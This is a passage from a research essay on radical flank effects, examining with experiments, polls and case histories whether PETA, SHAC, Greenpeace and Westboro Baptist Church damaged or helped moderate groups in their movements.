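As in Bongiorno's experiments, the researchers measured the standing of the people responsible and of their cause, but not of a separate moderate group. Feinberg and Willer later tested this with Simpson in the animal rights experiment, where a moderate group gained slightly from the presence of a radical one. The two results are compatible because the burglars count as part of the movement but not as part of a separate moderate group. The findings about the cause are harder to reconcile. The later experiment showed no such damage, although the researchers asked participants about eating less meat, not about agreement with the movement's aims.

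PETA's defence of its stunts suggests an objection to all of these experiments. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that researchers make sure every participant hears about a protest, whether it is mild or extreme. Outside the laboratory, an extreme action reaches far more people, and most peaceful marches reach almost nobody. This is a fair criticism, but greater reach helps a cause only if the extra people come to view it more favourably than if they had heard nothing, or if the attention itself puts the issue on the agenda. In the experiment on protests against Donald Trump, people who read about an extreme protest became more supportive of Trump, while people who read about a moderate one did not change significantly, so a larger audience would have made the result worse for the extreme protesters.

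Small losses might also accumulate. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports an experiment with 4,757 people who already cared more than average about animals. Social Change Lab counted blockades of KFC drive-throughs among the less effective protests and thought that using such tactics often could compound the damage. It also expected the general public to react worse. Both predictions are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them.

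### The Humane Society as a "slicker version" of PETA

The Humane Society of the United States, which renamed itself Humane World for Animals in 2025, campaigns against puppy mills and cramped cages for hens and pigs. It relies mainly on lobbying, lawsuits and undercover filming. In February 2010 the Center for Consumer Freedom, a nonprofit, launched HumaneWatch.org, a website meant to discredit the Humane Society. The nonprofit's head, Richard Berman, was a lobbyist for the food, alcohol and tobacco industries (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

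The Center for Public Integrity's *Dr. Evil fuels dogfight between AKC, Humane Society* traced some of the funding for Berman's centre. Berman's firm said that restaurants and food companies supported the centre, but US law does not require nonprofits to name their donors. Tax filings revealed a few, including the Grocery Manufacturers Association, which gave $90,000 in 2013. The centre spent $2.3 million on HumaneWatch in its first three years. According to a newsletter for dog breeders, a senior vice president at Berman's firm told an American Kennel Club conference in 2014 that the Humane Society drew its strength from perceived "moral authority", and that its critics had to take that authority away.

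One way to remove it was to bring up PETA. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Rebuttal HumaneWatch.org responds to the Times editorial board* (2011), HumaneWatch wrote that the Humane Society promoted a "PETA-like animal rights agenda" that the public did not know about. Berman (2014), in *The Humane Society of the United States*, an article for hunters, called the organisation "just a slicker version" of PETA that differed only in its public relations and short-term strategy. As evidence he pointed to its food policy director, a former PETA employee who had been behind "Holocaust on Your Plate", a PETA exhibition that had opened eleven years earlier.

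Berman also made the comparison in *13 Things You Didn't Know About HSUS*, an email he sent to a Utah state representative on 6 February 2014. He warned that Humane Society activists might visit the representative's office that day, and wrote that they shared the goals of "fringe animal liberation groups like PETA". The experiments on how radical groups affect opinions of moderate ones did not test what happens when an opponent describes a group to an official just before its activists might visit.

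Berman's case had some factual basis, because the Humane Society had hired people from PETA and other radical groups. A moderate organisation that recruits from the radical wing of its movement gains experienced staff, but it also gives opponents true facts to use against it. Still, few of the email's thirteen points concerned radicals, and only two tied senior staff to a radical group, the Animal Liberation Front, an underground network known for arson and raids on laboratories. Most were about money, above all the charge that the Humane Society raised funds with pictures of cats and dogs but gave only about 1% of the money to pet shelters. A Humane Society spokesman called this a false framing, saying the organisation had never been a grant-making body for shelters and helped them in other ways. If the campaign did reduce support for the Humane Society, it would be hard to tell how much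 of the loss was due to the comparison with PETA.

Berman's own figures suggest that the comparison had not caught on with the public. He cited an April 2013 poll of 1,011 adults, taken three years after HumaneWatch began, in which 82% thought the Humane Society was an umbrella group for local humane societies and 69% thought it gave most of its money to local organisations that care for cats and dogs. Berman presented these answers as proof of deception, but they also imply that most Americans still associated the organisation with pets rather than with an attack on meat-eating. He also reported that it had raised $131 million in 2011 and that its fundraising success was mostly recent. PETA had been notorious for years by then, so its notoriety had at least not stopped a moderate group from raising a lot of money.

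Moderates usually have to distance themselves from radicals, but here PETA itself made the comparison harder to believe by attacking the Humane Society. In November 2024 it covered the pavements around the Humane Society's Washington office with messages telling consumers not to trust the organisation. PETA's *'Don't Trust Them!' DC Ad Blitz Slams The Humane Society* (2024) accused it of making life worse for farm animals by promoting "animal welfare certified" labels on products from factory farms.

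### Radicals who change what moderates ask for

Radicals can also change moderates' ideas. Courtney Dillard's *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects* examines what the Humane Society and the Sierra Club, a long-established environmental group, published between 1970 and 2000. It compares the Humane Society's arguments before and after PETA appeared, and the Sierra Club's before and after the more radical Earth First! appeared. Scholars often expect organisations to drift towards the status quo as they age, but both moderate groups kept introducing new arguments that asked more of the public. Dillard therefore wanted to know whether moderates had begun to question accepted ideas about animals and nature after radicals had done so, and, as Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects* explains, what happened to their membership and donations if they did.

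Dillard did not set out to prove that the radicals caused the changes, and two movements would be too few to prove it. Attitudes to animals were changing throughout those thirty years, which could have influenced both PETA and the Humane Society. But a moderate group that adopts some of the radicals' arguments comes to resemble them more, even if it may also advance the cause, and this complicates the idea of a helpful radical flank. Berman complained that the Humane Society had changed in this way. He wrote that its earlier presidents were not vegetarians and that its guides used to direct shoppers to humanely produced meat, whereas all the recipes on its website were now vegan.

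### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Activists in Britain founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, the largest animal testing laboratory in Europe. The campaign lasted until 2014. Lawful activists in its public wing held demonstrations and sit-ins, while covert activists attacked the company's executives and sabotaged its property. Rune Ellefsen, a researcher at the University of Oslo, examined the results in *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018). The study, summarised in Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*, relied on interviews with activists from the public wing and with Huntingdon executives.

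The campaign worked best on Huntingdon's business partners. Many cut their ties and gave ethical reasons, but Huntingdon's executives said that most had been afraid of becoming targets. Organisers in the public wing acknowledged that the covert attacks gave them leverage by making their movement look more dangerous than it was. As when Staples turned to a milder environmental group, the companies didn't have to change their minds about the cause, although Staples was facing protests and Huntingdon's partners feared violence.

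Public approval of SHAC, however, fell as the violence increased, and people made little distinction between the campaign's public and covert wings. The government cracked down on the campaign and caught mostly members of the public wing, because those were the people it could find. They had officially distanced themselves from the attacks but, partly to show solidarity, had not condemned them. Companies began to deal with Huntingdon again as the crackdown weakened the covert wing's ability to intimidate them.

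SHAC is good evidence that the same radicals can help a campaign with companies while hurting it with the public and the state. It is weaker evidence about moderates in the usual sense. In 2009 an English court jailed seven SHAC activists, including its founders, for conspiracy to blackmail, so the authorities did not regard the leaders as peaceful or uninvolved. Ellefsen also limits his argument to cases in which the two wings cooperate, so his study can't show whether SHAC harmed animal charities unconnected to it.

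### The standing of PETA and of milder groups

PETA is more popular than the forum comment implies. In October 2025, YouGov's *Political, Activist, & Extremist Groups* (2025) found that 41% of US adults had a favourable opinion of it and 28% an unfavourable one. YouGov's March 2025 poll had almost the same results. The Sierra Club had the same 13-point margin in October, although far fewer people had an opinion of it. Even among Republicans, favourable opinions of PETA slightly outnumbered unfavourable ones.

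PETA's ratings by age are also hard to reconcile with a lasting stigma. People aged 65 and over viewed it favourably by a net 34 points, while those under 30 viewed it unfavourably by a net 5. If the campaigns of the 1990s and 2000s had done permanent damage, it should be most visible among people who were adults at the time. The comparison is at best weak evidence, because older people may like animal charities more, and younger people may have encountered PETA mainly through its provocations on social media.

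Milder groups do better than PETA when people judge them side by side. In a July 2019 survey by Ortez and colleagues, PETA had the lowest average rating of 13 organisations for its perceived impact on the health and well-being of pets, and the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) had the highest. Forty-two percent of respondents had heard of PETA but chose not to support it. Respondents also chose repeatedly between seven of the organisations, not including PETA, and the Humane Society finished second to the ASPCA, nine years after the launch of HumaneWatch. The focus on pets favoured both groups, since PETA is better known for its work on fur, farms and laboratories. But people could evidently dislike PETA and still think well of the Humane Society.

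Smaller groups may be more vulnerable to PETA's reputation. More than 60% of the pet owners in the survey had never heard of Mercy for Animals or Compassion Over Killing, which campaign for farm animals. People may judge these groups by their image of animal protection groups in general, as Bless and Schwarz predict for obscure politicians, and PETA has done a great deal to shape that image.

Trust in the wider animal protection field is high. Independent Sector's *Trust in Nonprofits and Philanthropy* (2026) reports that 61% of 3,000 US adults surveyed in April 2026 trusted animal and wildlife nonprofits to do what is right. Only human services charities scored higher, at 67%, while civil rights and environmental groups each scored 49%. *2026 State of Public Trust in the Charitable Sector* (2026), an infographic for donors, lists animal welfare organisations among those with the largest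 gains in "high trust" during 2025.

Trust might have been even higher without PETA, so these figures don't rule out harm. They also group shelters with activists, whom the public seems to view separately. The phrase "animal and wildlife nonprofits" probably makes people think of shelters and rescue centres rather than activists who want to end meat-eating. Faunalytics' *U.S. Public Opinion About The Animal Protection Movement* describes an older survey in which most Americans viewed animal protection favourably and supported its goals, but most also considered its activities "extreme" and had limited respect for its activists. If PETA left a stigma, it most likely affects animal *rights*, and Berman's campaign makes sense as an attempt to make people distrust the Humane Society by associating it with animal rights activism instead of shelters.

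The commenter's claim is therefore too broad. Experiments have shown that sexualised advertisements reduce support for PETA and that break-ins reduce support for animal rights activists, for at least a few minutes. The claim that PETA did lasting damage to animal protection in general is only an assertion, and current levels of trust give little reason to believe it. It is more plausible that PETA has made work harder for lesser-known groups that want people to stop eating animals, but none of these studies or polls tested this.

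## Greenpeace and the environmental movement

Greenpeace fits the forum commenter's list less obviously than PETA does. Activists founded it in Canada in 1971 to oppose nuclear weapons tests in Alaska, and they sailed towards the test site to "bear witness", following a Quaker tradition of protest. WTOP News' *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* (2026) lists later actions, including confronting whalers at sea, climbing a chemical plant's smokestack and covering the country house of Britain's then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in black fabric. Its activists often trespass, but they profess nonviolence, and other groups in the movement go much further.

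### Radical compared with whom

Paul Watson, a Greenpeace founder, left in 1978 to create one of those groups, the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, and began ramming whaling ships with a steel blade on the bow of his own ship. *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism* (Conner and Epstein, 2007) reports that he called his former colleagues "a bunch of wimps". Compared with Watson, a Greenpeace crew steering a small boat in front of a harpoon looks restrained.

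Hoffman (2009), in *Shades of Green*, mapped the corporate ties of 69 of the best-funded US environmental groups. The Environmental Defense Fund was near the centre of the network, while Greenpeace USA was one of 25 groups with no ties at all. Hoffman still treated two others as more extreme: Earth First!, whose members have sabotaged logging equipment, and the Earth Liberation Front, an underground network that sets fires. Greenpeace may have been less isolated than it appears on his map, because Conner and Epstein had described it two years earlier as working with Coca-Cola and General Electric on greener products.

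Sometimes Greenpeace is the group that settles with a company. Chief Executive's *Green Visigoths* describes how the commodities company Cargill settled with Greenpeace but still faced pressure from the Rainforest Action Network.

| Setting | The milder group | The harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Greenpeace | Sea Shepherd |
| Partnerships with US companies | Environmental Defense Fund | Greenpeace USA |
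| The dispute with Cargill | Greenpeace | Rainforest Action Network |

The mild groups have changed over time too. The Environmental Defense Fund's unofficial motto in the 1960s was "Sue the bastards!", according to the economist Thomas Lyon in the magazine Resources. Dillard traced how the Sierra Club's arguments became more demanding, and in the late 1990s the club decided to oppose all logging on federal land. Hoffman writes that this shut the club out of negotiations with the government but gave other environmental groups more bargaining power. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, a respectable organisation helped other groups by making a radical demand without using radical tactics.

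Opponents have reason to ignore these differences. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, titled one profile *Greenpeace, Earth First!, PETA*. In the 1990s the "Wise Use" movement, which opposed environmental regulation, tried to turn the public against environmentalists. *Movement as Network* (Rosenblatt, 2004) cites a 1991 newspaper interview in which Ron Arnold, a Wise Use leader, claimed that nobody had seen environmentalism as a problem before his movement did. Arnold was boasting, so his claim is weak evidence that the campaign worked, but it is better evidence that environmentalists had the kind of organised opponents that Scott Alexander's account of the weak man requires.

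### Brent Spar, Nazca and Golden Rice

Three controversies did more than most to damage Greenpeace's own name, and they differ in what people objected to.

The Brent Spar was a floating oil storage tank in the North Sea that Shell planned, with the British government's permission, to sink in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it in April 1995. Drivers in Germany and elsewhere boycotted Shell, a few people attacked German petrol stations, and Shell dropped the plan on 20 June. Late in the campaign, Greenpeace had announced that about 5,500 tonnes of oil remained aboard. Its activists had taken their samples from a pipe leading into the tanks, not the tanks, and the estimate was badly wrong. Greenpeace apologised to Shell that September, and an independent survey later put the figure at roughly 100 tonnes or less. Greenpeace maintained that its case had rested on the principle of not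 dumping industrial waste at sea, whatever the amount of oil.

Hoffman suggests that Greenpeace also wanted the occupation, staged with the media on hand, to restore its confrontational image. It had begun to work with companies in a friendlier way, and this had hurt its reputation among its own members and staff, who thought it had become too moderate.

Greenpeace's mistake over the oil could have hurt other environmental groups. British television editors said that summer that they had relied too heavily on Greenpeace's footage, and editors who feel misled by one campaigner may become warier of all of them. But Shell brought in the Environment Council, a moderate British charity that specialised in mediation, to run a series of public discussions about what to do with the structure. Policy also moved towards what Greenpeace wanted, even after its apology. In 1998 the governments responsible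 for the north-east Atlantic agreed to a general ban on dumping disused oil installations at sea.

Greenpeace's protest at Nazca, in Peru, caused offence purely because of its tactics. The Nazca lines are enormous figures that people made in the desert well over a thousand years ago by clearing away dark surface stones. In December 2014, during United Nations climate talks in Lima, Greenpeace activists entered a closed area and laid out a call for renewable energy in yellow cloth beside the figure of a hummingbird. Few of the delegates would have found that message shocking, but the activists left footprints in ground that can hold a trace for centuries. Peru's government was furious and sought to prosecute them, and Greenpeace apologised.

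Peruvian officials directed their anger at Greenpeace by name. The talks ended in an agreement within days, though governments had much weightier reasons to agree or disagree than the desert stunt. If the reputational damage spread to other groups, they were most likely small Peruvian environmental groups that the public barely knew. Finding out would have required surveys before and after the stunt, like those researchers later ran around protests by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, but nobody seems to have run them.

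Scientists engineered Golden Rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because a lack of the vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Greenpeace has opposed the crop for more than two decades, arguing that genetically modified plants carry risks and that varied diets are a better remedy. In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed an open letter urging Greenpeace to stop. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a crime against humanity. Greenpeace answered that nobody was blocking the rice and that it had not been shown to work. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but an appeals court there revoked the permits in 2024 after a petition from Greenpeace's regional branch and others.

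This episode is the closest to the forum debate, in which one participant worried that AI researchers would associate safety advocates with campaigners against genetically modified crops. Greenpeace opposed Golden Rice mostly by ordinary means such as reports, lobbying and lawsuits, yet it still enraged many eminent scientists. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, a radical agenda made a group less popular without hurting a moderate group in the same movement. The laureates' letter is consistent with that finding, since they singled out Greenpeace as the leader of the opposition to modern plant breeding and did not condemn environmentalists in general. Some other groups, such as Friends of the Earth, also opposed the rice, but if scientists thought less of them as a result, that would be because of their own position, not stigma by association.

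### Trust in Greenpeace and support for its cause

Greenpeace divides people more than most charities do. Faunalytics' *Study Shows Which Charities People Trust* describes an undated American survey of 21,942 people in which Greenpeace and PETA were among the least trusted of 20 prominent charities.

YouGov (2026) tracks the share of people in Britain who would consider donating to each charity, which is a stricter test of support than trust. Greenpeace's score rose by 0.7 points between 2025 and 2026, one of the ten largest gains. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a much gentler organisation, gained 1.1 points over the same period and reached 20.2. The two scores rose together, so Greenpeace's gain did not visibly hurt the milder group.

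Changes in Greenpeace's ratings also need to be compared with changes in other organisations' ratings. Trellis' *A global trust crisis* reports that trust in non-governmental organisations as a whole fell notably from 2024 to 2025, as did trust in companies and governments. A fall in trust in Greenpeace over that year would therefore not by itself show that the public had reacted to anything Greenpeace did.

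*'The most well-received ideology'*, by Murray, reports a YouGov poll in which environmentalism was Britain's best-liked ideology in every age group. Greenpeace has been staging provocations in Britain since the 1970s, so any lasting stigma they have caused cannot be very severe, though environmentalism might have been even more popular without Greenpeace. In the United States, Independent Sector found that people trust environmental groups less than animal charities. Radicals may have done more damage there, but party politics could explain the gap at least as well.

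### The stereotype of the typical environmentalist

People can approve of environmentalism and still dislike environmentalists. Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) examined whether this dislike makes people less willing to act in *The Ironic Impact of Activists*. They first asked Americans and Canadians to describe typical activists. The most frequent descriptions of environmentalists included "tree-hugger" and "hippie" (Sightline, 2013). Participants also saw activists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic.

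The psychologists then varied the messenger and kept the message the same. In one experiment, 89 undergraduates read a profile of a journalist and then an article about women's rights that she had supposedly written. One version of the profile made her a "typical" feminist who took part in rallies, another made her an "atypical" one who preferred milder methods, such as fundraising socials, and a third did not describe her commitment to feminism. Students then rated 22 statements about their own plans, such as getting involved in women's rights initiatives. Those who thought a typical feminist had written the article had weaker intentions to do such things than the others, according to the University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013).

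A study with 140 Americans had the same result for an environmentalist. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, explains that the typical environmentalist seemed to persuade people less because readers attributed more of the unpleasant traits to him and did not want to associate with someone like him. As in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the statistics fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. The samples were small, and participants may never have acted on the intentions they stated.

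These experiments partly support the commenter, since they show that an unattractive image of activists can weaken a cause's message, but they do not show that Greenpeace created that image. The words "hippie" and "tree-hugger" do not readily suggest people who board oil platforms, and the typical feminist in the experiment only went to rallies, which Simpson and colleagues would have classed as a moderate tactic. Readers responded better to an activist whose profile set her apart from the stereotype, although a moderate group can rarely count on its audience reading a profile first.

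### The Energy Transfer lawsuit

A court can also hold some protesters responsible for what others did, and in Greenpeace's case the damages were in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped in North Dakota to support the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared that the Dakota Access oil pipeline would endanger its water. Some of the protests were chaotic, and police made hundreds of arrests. The pipeline's developer, Energy Transfer, sued Greenpeace. The company's lawyer said that Greenpeace had exploited a small local dispute, paid and trained protesters, and sent lockboxes that people could use to attach themselves to equipment. Greenpeace said it had little or no involvement.

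In March 2025 a jury awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million, finding Greenpeace at fault for inciting illegal acts and for making false statements that harmed the company's reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the award to $345 million. On 2 November 2026 he refused to order a new trial, and Greenpeace said it would appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court, as KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports. Greenpeace USA's reported cash and assets are far smaller than the award.

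Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, under a European Union directive against lawsuits meant to silence public participation. National Law Review's *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Greenpeace's Collateral Attack on a Jury's Verdict* (2026) describes a 4–1 ruling in May that limited the Dutch case. In August, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the American lawsuit had no legal basis, and barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict.

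Greenpeace's defence is partly a complaint about stigma by association. Its lawyers argued that the jury pool was biased because many people in Morton County, where the trial took place, had bad memories of the protests. Gion was unpersuaded, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial. Greenpeace (2026) also objects that the case erases the Indigenous people who led the protests. If Greenpeace is right about the facts, a famous organisation is being held responsible for what less famous people did. This is the reverse of the commenter's picture, in which a notorious group harms its obscure allies.

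Liability has not spread to moderate environmental groups. The judgment is against three Greenpeace organisations only. An earlier federal lawsuit by Energy Transfer also named Earth First! and BankTrack, a Dutch group that monitors what banks finance, but a court dismissed it. The 2019 lawsuit targeted other activist groups too, as Isaac notes in *Greenpeace's attempt to swindle US courts just got harpooned*, an opinion piece hostile to Greenpeace.

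It is harder to tell whether the verdict has made other groups more cautious, because an organisation that drops a protest has no reason to announce it. Groups that do not train protesters or supply equipment have little to fear from the part of the case about illegal acts, but the defamation claims could worry more of them. Greenpeace International says that its own role was to add its name to an open letter to banks that more than 500 organisations signed. A careful group might now hesitate to sign a joint letter. That would hurt moderates, but through fear of litigation rather than damage to their reputation.

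### Companies that turn to moderates

Lyon calls groups such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network "bad cops" and groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund "good cops". The bad cops threaten a company's reputation, and the good cops offer expertise and an endorsement if the company changes. In 1990 McDonald's worked with the Environmental Defense Fund to reduce its waste, and replaced its polystyrene burger boxes with paper wrapping. A corporate executive who describes that partnership in Trellis rated campaign groups from 1 (friendliest to business) to 10 (most extreme), and gave PETA a 10. The executive was distinguishing between groups rather than judging them all by the worst.

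Staples is a common example of the same pattern. ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance led the campaign against the company, according to Veach's *Pressure on the Paper Production Industry* (2007). In the simpler account usually given, Staples responded to a threat from the Rainforest Action Network by asking the Environmental Defense Fund for help. ForestEthics and the Dogwood Alliance wrote to Staples in 1999 and launched a public campaign in November 2000, demanding among other things that its paper products contain an average of 50% recycled consumer waste within two years. Their coalition included the Rainforest Action Network, local Earth First! groups and the Sierra Club's student wing, according to LA Indymedia's *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free* (2002). American Whitewater's *Dogwood Alliance Scores Protection for Southern Forests* (2002) reports that activists held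 more than 600 protests at Staples shops.

In November 2002 Staples and the campaigners jointly announced a new policy. Staples promised an average of 30% recycled content, which it said it reached by 2006, and a gradual end to buying paper from endangered forests. About six months later it joined a group of companies that Metafore, a milder nonprofit, had organised to assess paper suppliers. So moderates did gain business from the campaign, whatever help the Environmental Defense Fund gave. But the protests also benefited the radicals, because Staples dealt directly with the people who had been picketing it.

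Kate Odziemkowska, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, studied the dealings of 500 large American companies with 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe* reports that she found more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships, and that companies partnered more often with moderate groups than with radical ones. Many companies looked for a partner only after activists had targeted them. By then partners were harder to find, because a moderate group that helps a company under attack risks looking like a traitor to its own movement.

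*The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), an earlier version of this research, examined when moderates take that risk. Moderates with few ties to radicals tended to avoid companies that the movement was attacking. Those with more ties could discuss this with the radicals first, and were more willing to work with such companies. Companies are not attacked at random, so Odziemkowska used US Environmental Protection Agency cases against them to help separate the effect of the attacks from other differences between companies.

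This finding complicates the advice moderates might draw from the Austrian experiment, in which they gained from a radical group only if they distanced themselves from it. Distancing may reassure the public, but a moderate group can also lose the relationships with radicals that let it accept a company's invitation. An official or executive who learns of those relationships, however, may count them against the group, as Berman hoped people would do with the Humane Society's former PETA staff.

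Working with companies can also damage a moderate group's reputation. Conner and Epstein describe research by Nicholas Switanek, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who classified more than 12,000 American environmental nonprofits by whether they worked with business. Groups that worked with business failed more often between 1999 and 2006. Hoffman found that groups with business ties had larger average budgets ($24.3 million compared with $7.6 million), but he looked only at large organisations, and wealthy groups may attract more corporate partners. Odziemkowska and her co-authors found that after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, donations fell by more than half for environmental groups that had worked with BP or any other oil and gas company.

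## Westboro Baptist Church and conservative Christians

The conservative Christians whose reputation Westboro Baptist Church supposedly damaged never regarded it as an ally, which sets it apart from PETA and Greenpeace. Those who opposed gay rights denounced it, and its members picketed their churches. Even so, gay-rights advocates and some conservatives have said that it turned Americans against the conservative position. Drawing on years of visits to the church, Barrett-Fox (2010) argues in the dissertation *Pray not for this People for their Good* that Westboro instead made other opponents of gay rights look reasonable.

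### A family church in Topeka

Fred Phelps founded Westboro in Topeka, Kansas, in 1955. He worked as a civil rights lawyer until the state disbarred him in 1979. In October 1999, Christianity Today's *Called to Hate?* reported that about 70 people attended regularly, most of them members of a family with 13 adult children and 48 grandchildren.

The pickets began in 1991, after Phelps complained to the city about gay men meeting for sex in a local park and found its response inadequate. Within two years church members were picketing funerals, including those of people who had died of AIDS. They became nationally notorious in 1998, when they picketed the funeral of Matthew Shepard, a gay student whom two men had beaten to death in Wyoming. In June 2005 they began picketing the funerals of American soldiers, with signs thanking God for the deaths. They believed God was killing soldiers to punish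 the United States for tolerating homosexuality.

Most politicians reacted only then. By March 2009, 41 states had restricted pickets at funerals, and Congress had passed a law to keep them out of national cemeteries. Barrett-Fox points out that the church had picketed gay people's funerals for well over a decade with relatively little outrage from politicians. The church was using the same tactic on different mourners, so how radical a tactic seems can depend heavily on who suffers from it.

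In 2006 church members picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine who had died in Iraq. They stood on public land about 1,000 feet away, according to *Snyder v. Phelps*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. Snyder's father sued, and a jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million. An appeals court overturned the award. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the church, holding that the constitutional right to free speech protected the picketers, who had been addressing public issues from a public place.

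Westboro had little interest in persuading anyone. Its members are strict Calvinists who believe that God decided at the start of time whom to save, and that nobody can earn salvation. In *God Hates, Part One* (Barrett-Fox and Trollinger), an interview about her research, Barrett-Fox explains that they picket to obey what they think is God's command, to reach any of the chosen who do not yet know they are chosen, and to let the damned know that they are damned. Public hatred even reassured them, because they expected the faithful to be few and unpopular. PETA and Greenpeace would presumably drop a tactic if they were sure it helped their opponents, but that would not have given Westboro a reason to stop.

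### A church that nobody could expel

Phelps called his church Primitive Baptist, after a small tradition whose congregations govern themselves, so no central body could expel it. A writer on a Primitive Baptist website wrote in 2008 that his own church did not recognise Phelps's ministry and found Westboro's actions deplorable. The Daily Herald's *Phelps' hate seen by some as aiding gay rights*, an Associated Press report from March 2014, states that Westboro had no ties to the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, or to any other mainstream Baptist group.

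Westboro showed its independence from other conservative Christians by protesting against them. In 2007 it picketed the funeral of Jerry Falwell, founder of the Moral Majority and one of the best-known Christian opponents of gay rights. It accused him of watering down his beliefs to win followers. It later protested against Kim Davis, according to The Society Pages. Davis was the Kentucky official who had become a heroine to many conservatives by refusing to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples.

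Conservative Christians could not discipline Westboro, and after the Snyder ruling nobody could hope to silence it with a lawsuit, but they could denounce it. Southern Baptist leaders spent a session of their 2003 annual meeting explaining how their opposition to same-sex unions differed from Phelps's protests. Richard Land, a senior official in the denomination, later assured readers that Phelps was not a Southern Baptist, although Phelps had not claimed to be one.

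### The complaint that Phelps discredited Christians

Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, argued in 1999 that Phelps discredited the church. It also blamed the press, because reporters who wanted a "balanced" story about homosexuality could always find him, and his signs photographed well. A weak man argument requires an opponent with a motive, but a reporter with no grudge against conservatives could do the same damage just by looking for a vivid quotation.

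The magazine's example was the church trial of Gregory Dell, a Methodist minister in Chicago who had conducted a union ceremony for a gay couple. Phelps picketed Dell's church, and journalists covered Phelps. Steven Williams, who prosecuted Dell for the United Methodist Church, said he had worried that everyone would think he shared Phelps's "crazy perspective". Bob Davies led Exodus, a ministry that encouraged gay people to change or resist their attractions. He said every such protest damaged the ministry's message, because nobody seeks help from a church they think hates them.

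Others later made similar complaints. Baptist News Global reported that Dinesh D'Souza, a conservative writer, said the church made Christianity look "extreme, fanatical and ridiculous". Michael Schuttloffel of the Kansas Catholic Conference told the Associated Press that supporters of gay marriage used Westboro to cut conversations short. Once linked to Phelps, he said, a speaker was "starting behind the eight ball", or at a disadvantage. Terry Fox, a Baptist minister in Wichita, complained that Phelps had become "the face of Christian work in Kansas" and once apologised for him on television. The comparison put these men on the defensive but did not silence them. Fox helped lead the campaign that added a ban on same-sex marriage to the Kansas constitution in 2005.

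When Phelps died in March 2014, several of his opponents said he had helped their cause. Cathy Renna, a consultant to gay-rights groups, said he had brought in allies "who are horrified by the hate". James Esseks of the American Civil Liberties Union thought people in the middle had looked at Phelps and decided they wanted no part of opposing gay rights. Matthew Shepard's mother, Judy, had often said "We love Fred" for the same reason, according to Tagg Magazine's *RIP, Fred Phelps* (2014). In *How Fred Phelps' antics hurt his anti-gay crusade*, the columnist Mary Sanchez (2014) recalls Phelps telling her in 1993 that he was the best friend gay people had. He meant that he told them the truth, but after his death she decided he had been their friend in a way he did not intend.

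Religion News Service's *Fred Phelps' hateful legacy may be the opposite of all he intended* gives the most specific account of how this might have worked. Ann Fontaine, a retired Episcopal priest, remembered delegates to her church's national conventions walking past Westboro's pickets on their way in. She believed Phelps had moved many undecided Episcopalians towards gay rights because they "did not want to be Freds". Her church voted to accept its first openly gay bishop in 2003. Albert Mohler, a leading Southern Baptist, regretted the change in opinion but agreed that Phelps had contributed to it. He said Phelps had made it easy to dismiss religious objections to homosexuality as hatred and had done "incalculable damage".

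People on both sides agreed, but both had reasons to like the story. Gay-rights advocates found it a satisfying irony about a man who had tormented them. It let conservatives blame their losses on Phelps's manners rather than on people hearing and rejecting their own views. But Tom Witt, who led the main gay-rights group in Kansas, called Phelps "an obscene footnote" and said that progress had begun well before the pickets.

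### Barrett-Fox's argument that Westboro was a useful foil

Barrett-Fox visited Westboro occasionally from 2004 and attended its Sunday services regularly for most of 2010. She travelled to pickets with its members and interviewed 46 members and regular participants. She also compared the church's sermons, signs and websites with publications from the Religious Right, a loose alliance of conservative Protestants and like-minded Catholics, Mormons and Jews that emerged in the late 1970s.

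She begins her comparison with six hostile statements about gay people and asks readers to guess who made them. All six come from prominent figures on the Religious Right, including Falwell and the broadcaster Pat Robertson, and none from Westboro. One speaker says that God will owe Sodom and Gomorrah an apology if he does not punish America for legalising same-sex marriage.

Westboro and the Religious Right also both opposed same-sex marriage and openly gay soldiers, and both taught that gay people who did not repent would go to hell. Westboro went further and called for the death penalty for sodomy, but Barrett-Fox considers the difference in tactics more important. From the early 1990s the Religious Right was moving from public biblical condemnation to arguments about health, personal choice and compassion, while Westboro kept the old language and made it cruder.

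According to Barrett-Fox, the Religious Right could use Westboro as a contrast. By calling Westboro hateful, it could present its own position, that God loves gay people and hates only what they do, as moderate. It could then keep opposing gay rights without seeming prejudiced. This is the contrast effect, but here the moderates deliberately drew attention to the comparison.

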